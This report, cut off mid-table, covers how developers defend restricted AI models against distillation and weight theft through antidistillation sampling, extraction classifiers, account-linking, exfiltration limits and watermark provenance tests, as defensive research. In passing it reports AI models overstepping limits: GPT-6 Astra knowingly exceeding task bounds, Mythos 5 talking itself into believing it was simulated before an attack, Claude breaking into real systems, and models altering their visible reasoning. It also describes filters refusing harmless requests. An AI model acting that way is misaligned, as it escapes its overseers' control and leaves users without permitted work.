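| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% success | 0.2% success |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% success | 0.9% success |

If each attack were a single request and each success produced one usable trace, collecting 10,000 traces would take about 18,500 requests at a 54% success rate, about 1.1 million at 0.9% and 5 million at 0.2%. An attack in OpenAI's test may involve several requests, so the real numbers could be higher.

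That is a large improvement, but OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together, so we can't tell from the test which change helped most. The attackers may also have missed weaknesses that people would find. In October OpenAI fixed a flaw in the feature that compresses long conversations. The flaw had exposed hidden reasoning to researchers despite protections added in August (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

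On October 12, Anthropic estimated from live use that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimate covers the combined effect of restrictions on moving reasoning, new classifiers and faster action against networks of fake accounts.

Real copiers are a better test than simulated ones, but Anthropic's estimate counts only the extraction it recognises, so it would miss tokens taken by a method the company hadn't noticed. Some distillers may also have moved to another company's models. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

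The larger problem with applying the figure to partners is that it counts only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't cover someone who quietly saves the model's finished exploits and reports.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens as a result. A trillion output tokens would cost $40 million at Mythos 5.2's list price, but much of the lost traffic was probably input tokens or requests to cheaper models.

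Some customers have permission to train on a model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* brief gives the example of adapting a model for the life sciences. Training on rewritten text would give such a partner a worse specialised model, unless the developer made an exception and provided the fuller records that a copier would also want.

### Answers designed to teach a student less

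Researchers have also tried to leave the reasoning visible but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method. The teacher model often has several reasonable next words to choose from, and the method favours those that would do most harm to a student model trained on them.

The developer doesn't know what student model a copier will use, so it tests the effect on a stand-in model, the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. The developer could score a possible next token directly by training the proxy on it for one small step and measuring how much ℓ rises. Doing this for every token in the vocabulary, at every position, would be far too slow.

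The researchers found a shortcut. Let g be the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. For very small changes, training on a token raises the loss in proportion to how much moving the weights along g raises that token's log-probability. The developer can therefore make a slightly worse copy of the proxy once, with weights θ + εg, and score all the tokens by comparing the two copies:

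Δ(token) = [ log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ) ] / ε

A token gets a high score if the worse copy is more likely to write it. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

p(token; teacher)^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ)

where τ is the usual setting for randomness and λ sets the strength of the defence. Each new token requires two extra calculations with the proxy, which can be much smaller than the teacher.

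Imagine a choice of three tokens with τ set to 1:

| Token | Teacher's probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.5 | 35% |
| B | 39.9% | 0.5 | 64% |
| C | 0.1% | 2 | 0.7% |

The defence makes B the most likely choice, which does no harm if B is as good a continuation as A. C is still rare, but it is now about seven times as likely as before. A trace thousands of tokens long will probably contain several tokens like C.

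In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The teacher could still solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems while writing traces that made the student worse than it was before training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when its accuracy fell to 20%. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student were different kinds of model.

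At a milder setting, the teacher got 80% of problems right. According to a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, a student trained on the teacher's traces at that setting scored about 45%, compared with 62% after training on ordinary traces. Most of the teacher's text looked sensible, but computer codes appeared in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a copier could get round the defence by filtering out such text.

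Reinforcement learning is a more serious threat to trace protection. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small Qwen student on traces protected at three strengths. The protection cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, respectively. Straight after distillation, it seemed to work. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unprotected traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, mainly because it made the teacher so bad.

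They think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product. It would be especially hard to accept in security work, where one wrong step can make an exploit fail or a patch unsafe.

Later researchers have focused on making the changes less noticeable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game between the developer and a copier who tries to detect tampering, and alters only a few influential parts of each trace. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the original method could make a model switch languages halfway through an English question and still reach the right answer, and proposes a defence meant to keep the reasoning fluent. More natural text should be harder to filter, but it must also keep harming a student model after reinforcement learning, which the original method failed to do.

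### Evaluators who need the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it can also prevent outside testers from learning why the model did something dangerous. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed that it had often recognised the limits of its task and exceeded them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The testers could not have distinguished this from a misunderstanding based on the actions alone.

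In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar discusses a similar case. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The office asks for evidence other than transcripts. This is reasonable because models can sometimes control what they write in their reasoning. In OpenAI's tests on medium-length reasoning, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

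An evaluator with raw traces from a model without safeguards holds some of the best training data a copier could get. To make large-scale copying harder, the developer could let evaluators read the traces on its own machines but not download them. However, the developer could then see what evaluators were examining, and evaluators would find it harder to use their own tools.

### Partners that host the weights

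A partner that runs the model on its own machines can bypass every restriction on outputs if it can copy the weights. The developer can try to make copying slow, hard to authorise and easy to notice.

One method is to limit how fast data can leave the machines. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is r bytes per second, copying them takes S/r seconds. For a terabyte at one megabyte per second:

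10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That gives the host's staff more than a week to notice, provided someone checks. The limit has to apply to all the machines together, because if a hundred machines could each send a megabyte per second, a thief who controlled them all would need less than three hours. Rounding the weights so that they take up half the space would also halve the time, but the copied model would perform somewhat worse.

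The same limit would barely slow the theft of transcripts. Ten thousand of them, at about 800 megabytes, would take around 13 minutes.

A limit on outbound data also has to allow for the legitimate text that a popular model sends. One megabyte per second is roughly 250,000 tokens per second, which may be too little for a large cloud service. A higher limit would let a thief copy the weights faster, so the host would do better to separate the machines that hold weights from those that send answers to customers. The host also needs a faster approved route for moving the model to a new data centre, which it has to guard more closely.

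Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, so a thief has to deceive or recruit two people, or steal two accounts. This slows engineers down, especially when they need to repair a failing service at night. Other controls stop staff devices from running unapproved software, keep weights out of unapproved cloud storage, and isolate sensitive networks so that an intruder on an ordinary machine can't easily reach them.

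These are Anthropic's own controls, and a host's may differ. The company's August account withholds caveats about six of the ten controls it lists and doesn't identify the six, so outsiders can't judge how well the whole set works. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop "sophisticated insiders". Under its February definition, these include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Some of a cloud host's administrators could have equivalent access.

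Physically and organisationally separate hardware gives stronger isolation. Claude Gov, for example, runs in the Secret and Top Secret clouds that Amazon operates for the US government. A thief would have to get data out of a closed network, but the isolation can make it harder for the developer to see what happens inside that network.

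## Can extraction be noticed while it is happening?

Developers can often notice extraction as it happens if the copier asks for hidden reasoning or spreads its requests over many accounts. They are much less likely to notice a vetted partner that saves the answers to plausible security work, because each request looks legitimate and there may be only one account. Monitoring can examine single requests, everything an account sends, and groups of accounts that seem to share an operator.

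### Screening each request

A classifier can read a request and estimate whether the sender is trying to obtain the model's hidden reasoning. Some copiers ask for it outright, while others disguise the attempt as an ordinary task such as translation. Anthropic's current system uses two classifiers in sequence. In-house and outside teams attacked it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found, according to KultureGeek. The company says the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of honest requests. The Straits Times quotes the company as calling the system "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against bioweapons work.

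Anthropic had already used a two-stage design against jailbreaks. A single, more thorough classifier had more than halved successful attacks by human testers, but it needed 50% more computing power. In the two-stage design, a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. It doesn't matter much if the first classifier wrongly flags many exchanges, because its flag alone doesn't block anyone.

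Suppose the first stage flags 5% of honest requests and 95% of extraction attempts, and the second stage confirms 2% of those honest requests and 95% of those attempts. Together they would have

false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

detection rate = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

The expensive second-stage classifier would run on only about one request in 20, but it can also discard real detections. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. thezvi reports that the second stage there cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real detections.

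In October the extraction classifier covered Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic planned to add it to any future model powerful enough to attract distillers. Mythos 5.2, released a month later, fits that description, but Anthropic has not confirmed that the classifier covers it. Even if it does, the classifier could miss a partner that wants only finished exploits and reports, because it looks for attempts to get hidden reasoning, which that partner does not need.

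A developer also has to decide whether to tell customers when it flags them. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic ran one safeguard, separate from those for cybersecurity and biology, without showing customers when it took effect. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic later called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the flags visible. Honest customers can now see mistaken flags and complain about them, but copiers can also see which of their attempts failed.

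### Patterns across an account

A request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious among thousands of similar ones. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every finding with complete reasoning. Many customers might write that once, but in the campaigns Anthropic caught, variations arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The company looks for heavy volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that is especially valuable for training a model.

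Even a weak sign becomes useful when the developer can count it. Suppose 10% of ordinary requests ask for a full explanation together with an answer that a program can check, and 20% of a copier's requests do. One such request tells the developer very little. In 100 requests, an ordinary account would produce about 10, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

In 100 requests, the copier's 20 would be about 3.3 standard deviations above the expected 10, which is suspicious but will happen by chance in a large customer base. In 1,000 requests, the copier's 200 would be more than 10 standard deviations above the expected 100, which could not plausibly be explained by chance.

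The calculation depends on the 10% rate for an average customer. If honest security firms also ask for explained, checkable answers 20% of the time, a firm copying the model looks exactly like its peers. A developer would have to compare each partner with similar partners or with its own past behaviour, and a new programme has little data on either.

Account-level checks can also catch misuse that is invisible in any single exchange. In Anthropic's September case studies, a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no individual exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its users.

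### Links between accounts

A copier can defeat account-level counting by using more accounts. If it splits those 1,000 requests among 100 accounts, each sends 10, of which about two carry the sign instead of one, a difference too small to act on. The developer therefore has to work out which accounts belong together before counting their requests.

Shared payment methods, similar wording and coordinated timing help show that separate accounts belong to one operation. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent identical patterns of traffic in sync. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require identity checks when it sees signs such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail.

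Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts in this way, sometimes within two hours of an operation starting. Two hours may still be too long. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate a copier could make about 250,000 exchanges in two hours. At 20 exchanges per transcript, that is 12,500 transcripts, more than the 10,000 in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. However, few campaigns would start so fast, and the first hours of traffic may be poor training data.

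Linking accounts does little against a partner that uses only its own account. Linking could still help with a stolen key if the thief's wording or network addresses match those of a known proxy network. A developer could also look inside a partner's account for several users who have begun to send the same unusual requests.

### How many flags are real?

A false-positive rate below 0.1% sounds as if nearly every flag must be correct. Whether that is so depends on how common extraction is. Let b be the share of requests that are extraction attempts, d the share of those attempts that the system detects, and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged request is a real attempt is

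d·b / [ d·b + f·(1 − b) ]

If 100 of a million daily requests were extraction attempts, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate requests would flag 90 real attempts and about 1,000 legitimate requests. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Its flags would be much more reliable if the developer applied the same test once to each of 50 partners, one of which was extracting the model, because extraction would then account for 1 in 50 cases instead of 1 in 10,000.

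| What the developer tests | Real cases | False-positive rate | Expected real flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 requests | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50 partners | 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50 partners | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 4.9 | 16% |

The last row assumes that honest partner work sets off the test 10% of the time. All the figures are illustrative except the 0.1%, which is the upper limit Anthropic gives for its classifier.

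Sorting flags by account makes the 8% less discouraging. If the 100 extraction requests came from one account, about 90 of them would be flagged, while most of the thousand false flags would be scattered among other customers, so a reviewer would find the copier quickly. This works badly only when many false flags fall on the same honest customer, which is likely for anyone whose work resembles extraction.

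Concentrating on riskier customers helps for the same reason. Anthropic did this when it initially applied its rule against editing conversations only to new accounts. If new accounts sent a tenth of the million requests and all 100 extraction attempts, about 47% of the flags on those accounts would be correct. Such a policy would check long-standing partners last.

The 95% in the table is harder to achieve than it looks, because a low false-positive rate per request can still mean a high one per partner. If 0.1% of honest requests are flagged, an honest partner that sends 1,000 requests a day will get about one false flag a day. If one flag made a partner a suspect, all 50 partners would soon be suspects. The developer therefore needs a separate threshold for partners, such as an unusual number of flags in a month, and has to measure how often honest partners cross it. Neither Anthropic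 nor OpenAI has published such a figure.

If the true figure is near 10%, the system would flag about six of the 50 partners. A developer could reasonably call all six and ask what they were doing, but cutting them all off would be wrong, since five would probably be honest and might be using the model to protect a hospital or a power grid.

### Why honest partners look suspicious

Security testing produces most of the patterns that Anthropic treats as warning signs of extraction. A scanner that checks a large program gives the model the same instructions for each file, at high volume and often overnight. Its requests cover a narrow range of valuable skills, and the answers contain the working exploits that someone copying the model would want.

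Evaluators repeat themselves even more, because one attempt at a task is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a single security challenge 122 times across several models in four days, according to ai.rud.is. An evaluator may also need to test the filters. Forrester predicted in June that the first document about Fable 5 that security teams shared would be a guide to getting round its safeguards. In an account log, a professional trying dozens of ways past a filter may look just like a copier doing the same.

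Existing filters make mistakes with honest users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that at Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The question soon worked normally. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall but 17.6% of those where its safeguards had passed work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers would keep blocking some harmless or borderline work because it wanted a wider safety margin. These filters guard against dangerous answers rather than copying, so their error rates may differ from those of filters for copying, but their mistakes show how hard it is to judge a request without knowing who sent it and why.

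Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology. Its September report describes toxin research that could lead to medicines or weapons, and says a classifier cannot allow the benefits while preventing the harm if it cannot identify the user's intent. The company also wants information about the account and the institution. A developer has more of this information about a partner than about other users, and could ask the partner for more.

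### Work plans and partners' own logs

A partner could tell the developer in advance which software it will test, when, with how many automated agents, and roughly how many requests it will make. The developer could then ignore a burst of scanning that matches the plan and investigate one that doesn't. Advance notice would also help a partner that has permission to distil the model, because its open collection of training data would look like extraction to a monitor with no record of that permission.

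In the example of 50 partners, suppose the plans cut the false-positive rate from 10% to 2%. The share of flags that were real would rise from 16% to 48%. But a dishonest partner could write a plan that covered its copying. If the plans also lowered the chance of catching such a partner from 90% to 60%, the share would be 38%. The developer would still have far fewer false alarms to investigate, but would miss more real cases. Plans would also be a burden for security teams, who often can't predict when they will have to respond to an attack.

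The partner's own logs could show which employee started a job, which customer or repair ticket it was for, and who later opened or moved the stored answers, none of which the developer's servers record. If the developer questioned a burst of 5,000 requests, an honest partner could match them to a project within a day. The same logs might reveal an employee who had copied the stored answers.

These logs help only if someone looks at them. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an evaluation partner, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, including unexpected outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's first reply did not answer the question, so the office asked it again, along with a question about the environments' network logs.

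Logs are also weak evidence against the organisation that keeps them. A partner that had decided to copy the model could edit its logs or train the copy on a machine that kept none. Sending each log entry to the developer as it is written would make later editing harder, but it wouldn't reveal training on an unconnected computer. Partner logs are therefore more useful for detecting insiders and thieves than for detecting a dishonest partner.

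### Why detection needs stored requests

To count requests over a month, the developer has to keep some data from each one. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models began in June without its current exemptions. According to Forrester, the rule applied on other companies' cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own, and overrode contracts that promised zero retention.

The company promised to use the stored data only for safety and not to train new models on it. It said it would log each time a person viewed the data and would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The company argued that some misuse shows up only across many requests, and this also applies to someone who copies a model slowly.

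Customers with strict confidentiality rules have good reasons to object to having their requests retained. A security firm's requests may contain a client's source code and details of unfixed flaws. A store of such requests would be a valuable target for thieves, and a court or government might demand access to it. Forrester warns that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". The writer at ai.rud.is finds the case for retention sound and standard in computer security, but points out that Anthropic is putting its ability to detect misuse ahead of its customers' preference. He or she expects some heavily regulated customers to leave.

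A thirty-day retention period may also be too short. A copier who took 100 transcripts a day would need 100 days to collect 10,000, and the developer would never hold more than 3,000 of them at once. The developer could keep counts and short statistical summaries for longer than the text. These would show whether a partner had made an unusual number of similar requests, and they would be much less sensitive than the requests. But they would cover only the features someone had thought to count, so they would be little use for finding a new method of extraction.

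Full records allow the developer to re-examine past activity when a new concern arises. In July, after learning of similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The automated search missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. A 30-day limit on those records would have destroyed the evidence months earlier. Stored records also have to be checked, since the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

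### Eleven months without filters or their records

Developers may also fail to check traffic because they trust its source. For eleven months, for example, Anthropic ran no biology classifiers on the human feedback platforms used by about 50,000 contractors.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. An engineer looking at the usual reports would therefore have seen no flags from these platforms and no sign that any were missing. The company's February *Risk Report* also did not treat the platforms as a possible source of risk.

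Anthropic found that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to The Next Web. CB-1 is Anthropic's term for the less capable of two classes of people who might seek chemical or biological weapons. The vast majority of contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could still review them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms and 378 from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse.

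That result is fairly reassuring about biology, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having noticed the dangerous transcripts. It also gives some idea of how a monitor behaves on trusted traffic, since about 95% of the high-risk transcripts came from people doing their jobs. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps of the same kind that it didn't know about, and raised its estimate of the risk for the earlier period from very low to low.

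The same mistake is easy to make in a privileged access programme, because the developer already trusts its partners and gives them exemptions. An exemption that lets a partner request exploits shouldn't also remove the record of how many it requested. The developer could test for this by sending a harmless request that should be flagged from each exempt account and checking that the flag reaches a reviewer.

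Checking a small sample of traffic is a partial alternative to checking all of it. Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2% of some of its internal traffic, and according to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in that traffic. thezvi argues for checking a random share of all traffic, including the parts that seem safe, so that no area goes unwatched. At 0.2%, a reviewer would see about 20 of a partner's 10,000 transcripts. If they came from someone copying the model who kept to plausible security work, all 20 might look honest.

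## Can a suspect model be shown to derive from the restricted one?

A developer can sometimes show that a suspect model learned from its own model's text, especially if that text carried a watermark and the developer can examine the suspect's weights. Showing which partner the text came from is much harder. No developer has published such a test on a suspected copy of a restricted model, and the public accusations so far rest mainly on account data. The accuracy figures below come from experiments with fairly small student models, none of which learned to do offensive cyber work.

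### What the investigator can examine

If the suspect model's owner has released its weights, an investigator can run any text through it and read the probability it assigns to each possible next token. If the owner only sells access, the investigator can send questions and read the answers, but those answers may come from a different model. When Moonshot was silently passing some customers' requests to Claude, an investigator querying Kimi might have been testing Claude instead.

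*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) draws a second distinction, based on whether the investigator knows what text the suspect model may have been trained on. A developer whose model was copied through thousands of anonymous accounts usually doesn't know. A developer that suspects a partner may still have a record of the answers its model gave that partner, which makes the test far more sensitive.

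### Watermarks that survive training

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choices that hardly matter to the reader. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can detect the pattern by counting the green tokens. A student model trained on this text picks up some of the same preferences because it learns to imitate the teacher's word choices.

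Running an ordinary watermark detector on the student's writing works poorly. The preferences show up only after sequences of tokens that occurred in the marked training text, and most of the student's writing contains other sequences. Sander and colleagues instead use this procedure:

1. Collect marked text from the teacher, ideally the text the suspect trained on, or otherwise new text of the same kind.
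2. With the weights, feed this text to the suspect and record the token it favours at each position. Without them, ask the suspect similar questions and score only the tokens that follow sequences found in the teacher's text.
3. Count each combination of preceding tokens and next token once. Skip sequences that have already appeared in the text given to the suspect, since it may simply be copying from there.
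4. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance that a model with no marked text in its training would favour at least as many green tokens.

Without the third step, the query-only test produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen marked text, which would look like overwhelming evidence against an innocent company.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model on another Llama model's answers and varied the share that carried the watermark.

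| Access to the suspect | Investigator has the training text | Investigator has only similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Queries only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

Claude's watermark has a different design. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which the key replaces the random numbers used to choose between suitable words. *TextSeal* (2026) tested SynthID and two other watermarks by distilling a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model into a 3-billion-weight Qwen student. Researchers who had the student's weights and training text could still easily detect all three.

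The watermark suits restricted cyber models less well. Anthropic says code generally carries less of it than other writing, because changing a token can break a program. An exploit would therefore carry a weaker mark than the explanation around it. The watermark is also new, so answers saved from Mythos Preview in April presumably carry no mark. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from the start for models launched in the European Union since August 2, 2026. That should include Mythos 5.2 if Anthropic offers it there.

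### A formal test

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple version of the watermark test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's output is independent of the teacher's secret key, k. The investigator chooses n pieces of text, x₁ to xₙ, has the suspect write one token after each, and calculates the share that are green:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ the token after xᵢ is green under k ]

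The term in the sum is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. If the null hypothesis is true, g should be close to γ, the share of the vocabulary on the green list. When g is higher than γ, a cautious p-value is

p = exp( −2n · (g − γ)² )

If the investigator accuses the suspect only when p is at most α, the chance of accusing a model that is independent of the key is at most α.

Suppose γ is 25% and the suspect picks green tokens 26% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, p is about 0.14, which is weak evidence. With 100,000 tokens, p falls to about two in a billion. An investigator who can collect enough text can therefore detect even a tiny preference. The formula doesn't give the rate of missed copies, which depends on how strongly the student absorbed the watermark.

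Xu and colleagues also tried to strengthen that absorption. Their method uses a stand-in for the unknown student and promotes green tokens to which the stand-in already assigns a high probability. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 with the teacher's accuracy held equal. The gain is useful, but a p-value of 0.01 would be weak evidence for a public accusation.

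### Testing through an interface

The query-only version of Sander and colleagues' test loses much of its power when the watermark depends on longer sequences of tokens, because fewer of those sequences recur. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal in the overall direction in which training on marked text moves a model.

They measure that direction with a small model of their own, the probe. For each of the suspect's answers, they calculate how the probe's weights would have to change to make the answer more likely, then average the results. They do the same for text that the teacher writes under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. They remove the directions that ordinary, undistilled models have in common, and measure how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches each key's. If S(k) is the match for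 key k, k* is the real key and there are M decoys,

p = [ 1 + number of decoys with S(kⱼ) ≥ S(k*) ] / (M + 1)

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, which the suspect gets only if the real key beats every decoy.

The researchers distilled 1,200 student models of 24 designs on mathematical reasoning. With a threshold that should falsely flag 0.1% of innocent models, their new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older query-only test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The new test detected 78% of 50 students trained on SynthID text with the three-token setting.

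Investigators have to question a suspect model on the subject it may have copied. When the researchers used the three-token watermark to test student models trained on maths with programming questions, they detected only 8% of them, even with a 5% false-positive threshold. A developer worried about exploit writing would have to use security questions, and a negative result would be weak evidence that nothing was copied in other subjects.

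The stated false-positive rate is an average over keys. At a nominal 5%, the typical key falsely flagged 4.3% of clean models, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged 23% to 26%. Chance explains part of that high rate, since in a test of this size the worst of 1,000 keys with a true rate of 5% would be expected to reach up to about 13.5%. Before using a result against anyone, a developer should test its own key on many models that could not have trained on its text.

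### Agreement without a watermark

If the teacher's text had no watermark, the investigator can check whether the suspect agrees with the teacher more than unrelated models do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the suspect and the teacher the same prompts, counts how often their output tokens match, and repeats the count with independently developed control models in place of the suspect. It then compares the match rates using a z-test, a standard test for two proportions. If the suspect matched the teacher on 40% of 1,000 prompts and a control matched it on 35%, a one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.01.

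The result depends on which models are used as controls. The paper's example is a French-language model that writes Python, for which the best controls are other French models that write Python. If the controls were general English models, any French Python model might look related to the original. The right controls for a restricted cyber model would be equally capable cyber models that had learned nothing from it, and few of those exist.

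Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, build their own comparison models instead. They assume that the developer has logs of the suspect's requests. They fine-tune 50 "shadow" models on the teacher's reasoning for those requests and 50 on reference answers from another source, then measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning. For each request i, they fit one bell curve to the scores of the distilled shadows and another to the scores of the independent ones. The suspect's total is

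Λ = Σᵢ log [ likelihood of its score if distilled / likelihood if independent ]

The p-value comes from ranking Λ against the totals of the independent shadows. Single requests barely separated the two groups, but the sum over 500 requests separated them completely. The test detected every distilled suspect and produced no false positives at a significance level of 0.02, the lowest that 50 shadows allow.

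This perfect score overstates what the test could do in a real dispute. The suspects came from the same base model and training procedure as the shadows, and Chen and Du acknowledge that their test assumes this. The independent shadows were not trained on another model's reasoning, so a suspect lawfully trained on a different teacher's reasoning might resemble the distilled group. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

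Limited access to the suspect model also restricts these tests. *Stemma* (2026) can test a suspect model using only its text answers, but it assumes that the model's owner isn't detecting the test questions or altering the answers to them. A company hiding a copy would have good reason to do both.

### Comparing weights

Comparing weights can reveal a stolen model even after the thief has trained it further. Developers start training from random weights, and later training doesn't completely erase the relationship between two models that started from the same ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models had independent starting points, and gives exact p-values under certain assumptions about design and training. It correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models, and remained effective when one model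 had been extensively fine-tuned.

A thief could disguise the weights by rearranging them without changing what the model does. The researchers therefore built a second test that matches the models' internal activity instead of their weights. It reliably found related models in their experiments but, unlike the first test, does not give exact p-values.

Neither test is meant to detect distillation. A student built on Llama starts from Llama's weights, so comparing weights would connect it to Llama and show no link with a Claude teacher. Because distillation would not produce a match, a match with Claude's weights is strong evidence that someone took them. If Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, a match could not show which product the thief took them from.

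A thief might keep the stolen weights private and sell access. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test for that case based on the order of the original model's training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a derivative's behaviour should correlate with that order. An independent model's behaviour should show no such correlation, because the order was random. The developer needs a full record of the order but doesn't need to have added a watermark.

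The thief could also defeat the comparison of weights by distilling the stolen model into a new one. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) counters this with a watermark in the weights of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many internal sub-networks. The researchers distilled each of two watermarked models into an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights. They detected the watermark in 79% and 81% of the two students' texts, compared with about 1% for students of unmarked models.

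### Why resemblance proves little

The web contains a lot of text by ChatGPT, Claude and other models, including conversations in which they give their names. A developer that trains on web pages can end up with a model that calls itself Claude without having sent Claude a request. A careful copier can also delete the names from the training data, so a model that gives its name correctly may still be a copy.

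Similarity in style is no better as evidence of derivation. The early imitations of ChatGPT copied its tone but lacked most of its ability, and a student that learned through scores or practice tasks could become capable without picking up its teacher's tone. A difference in style doesn't clear a suspect either. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that classifiers could readily tell distilled students from their teachers, at least about as easily as they could tell apart models from the same family.

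A watermark is better evidence because hardly anyone could reproduce it by accident, but it shows only that marked text got into the training data. The suspect model's developer might have scraped that text from public websites, or trained on answers from an intermediate model distilled from the restricted one. The main watermark experiments used models trained directly on the watermarked model's output, so it is unclear how much of the signal would survive a second round of distillation.

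A suspect model is less likely to have been trained innocently on a restricted model's text, because much less of that text is public. Some is public, because partners publish patches and security reports that the restricted model may have helped to write. A watermark key used only for Mythos would at least rule out the far larger amount of public text from other Claude models as the source of a detected watermark. Anthropic has not said publicly whether Mythos has such a key.

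### Paraphrasing, mixing and further training

A copier can have another model reword the answers before training on them, which replaces many of the word choices that carry a watermark. The copier can also dilute the answers with other data, or further train the model trained on them using unrelated text. Detection rates in the table use a 5% false-positive threshold. The watermark in Chang and colleagues' paraphrasing tests depended on three preceding tokens.

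| Evidence | Paraphrasing | Mixing | Further training |
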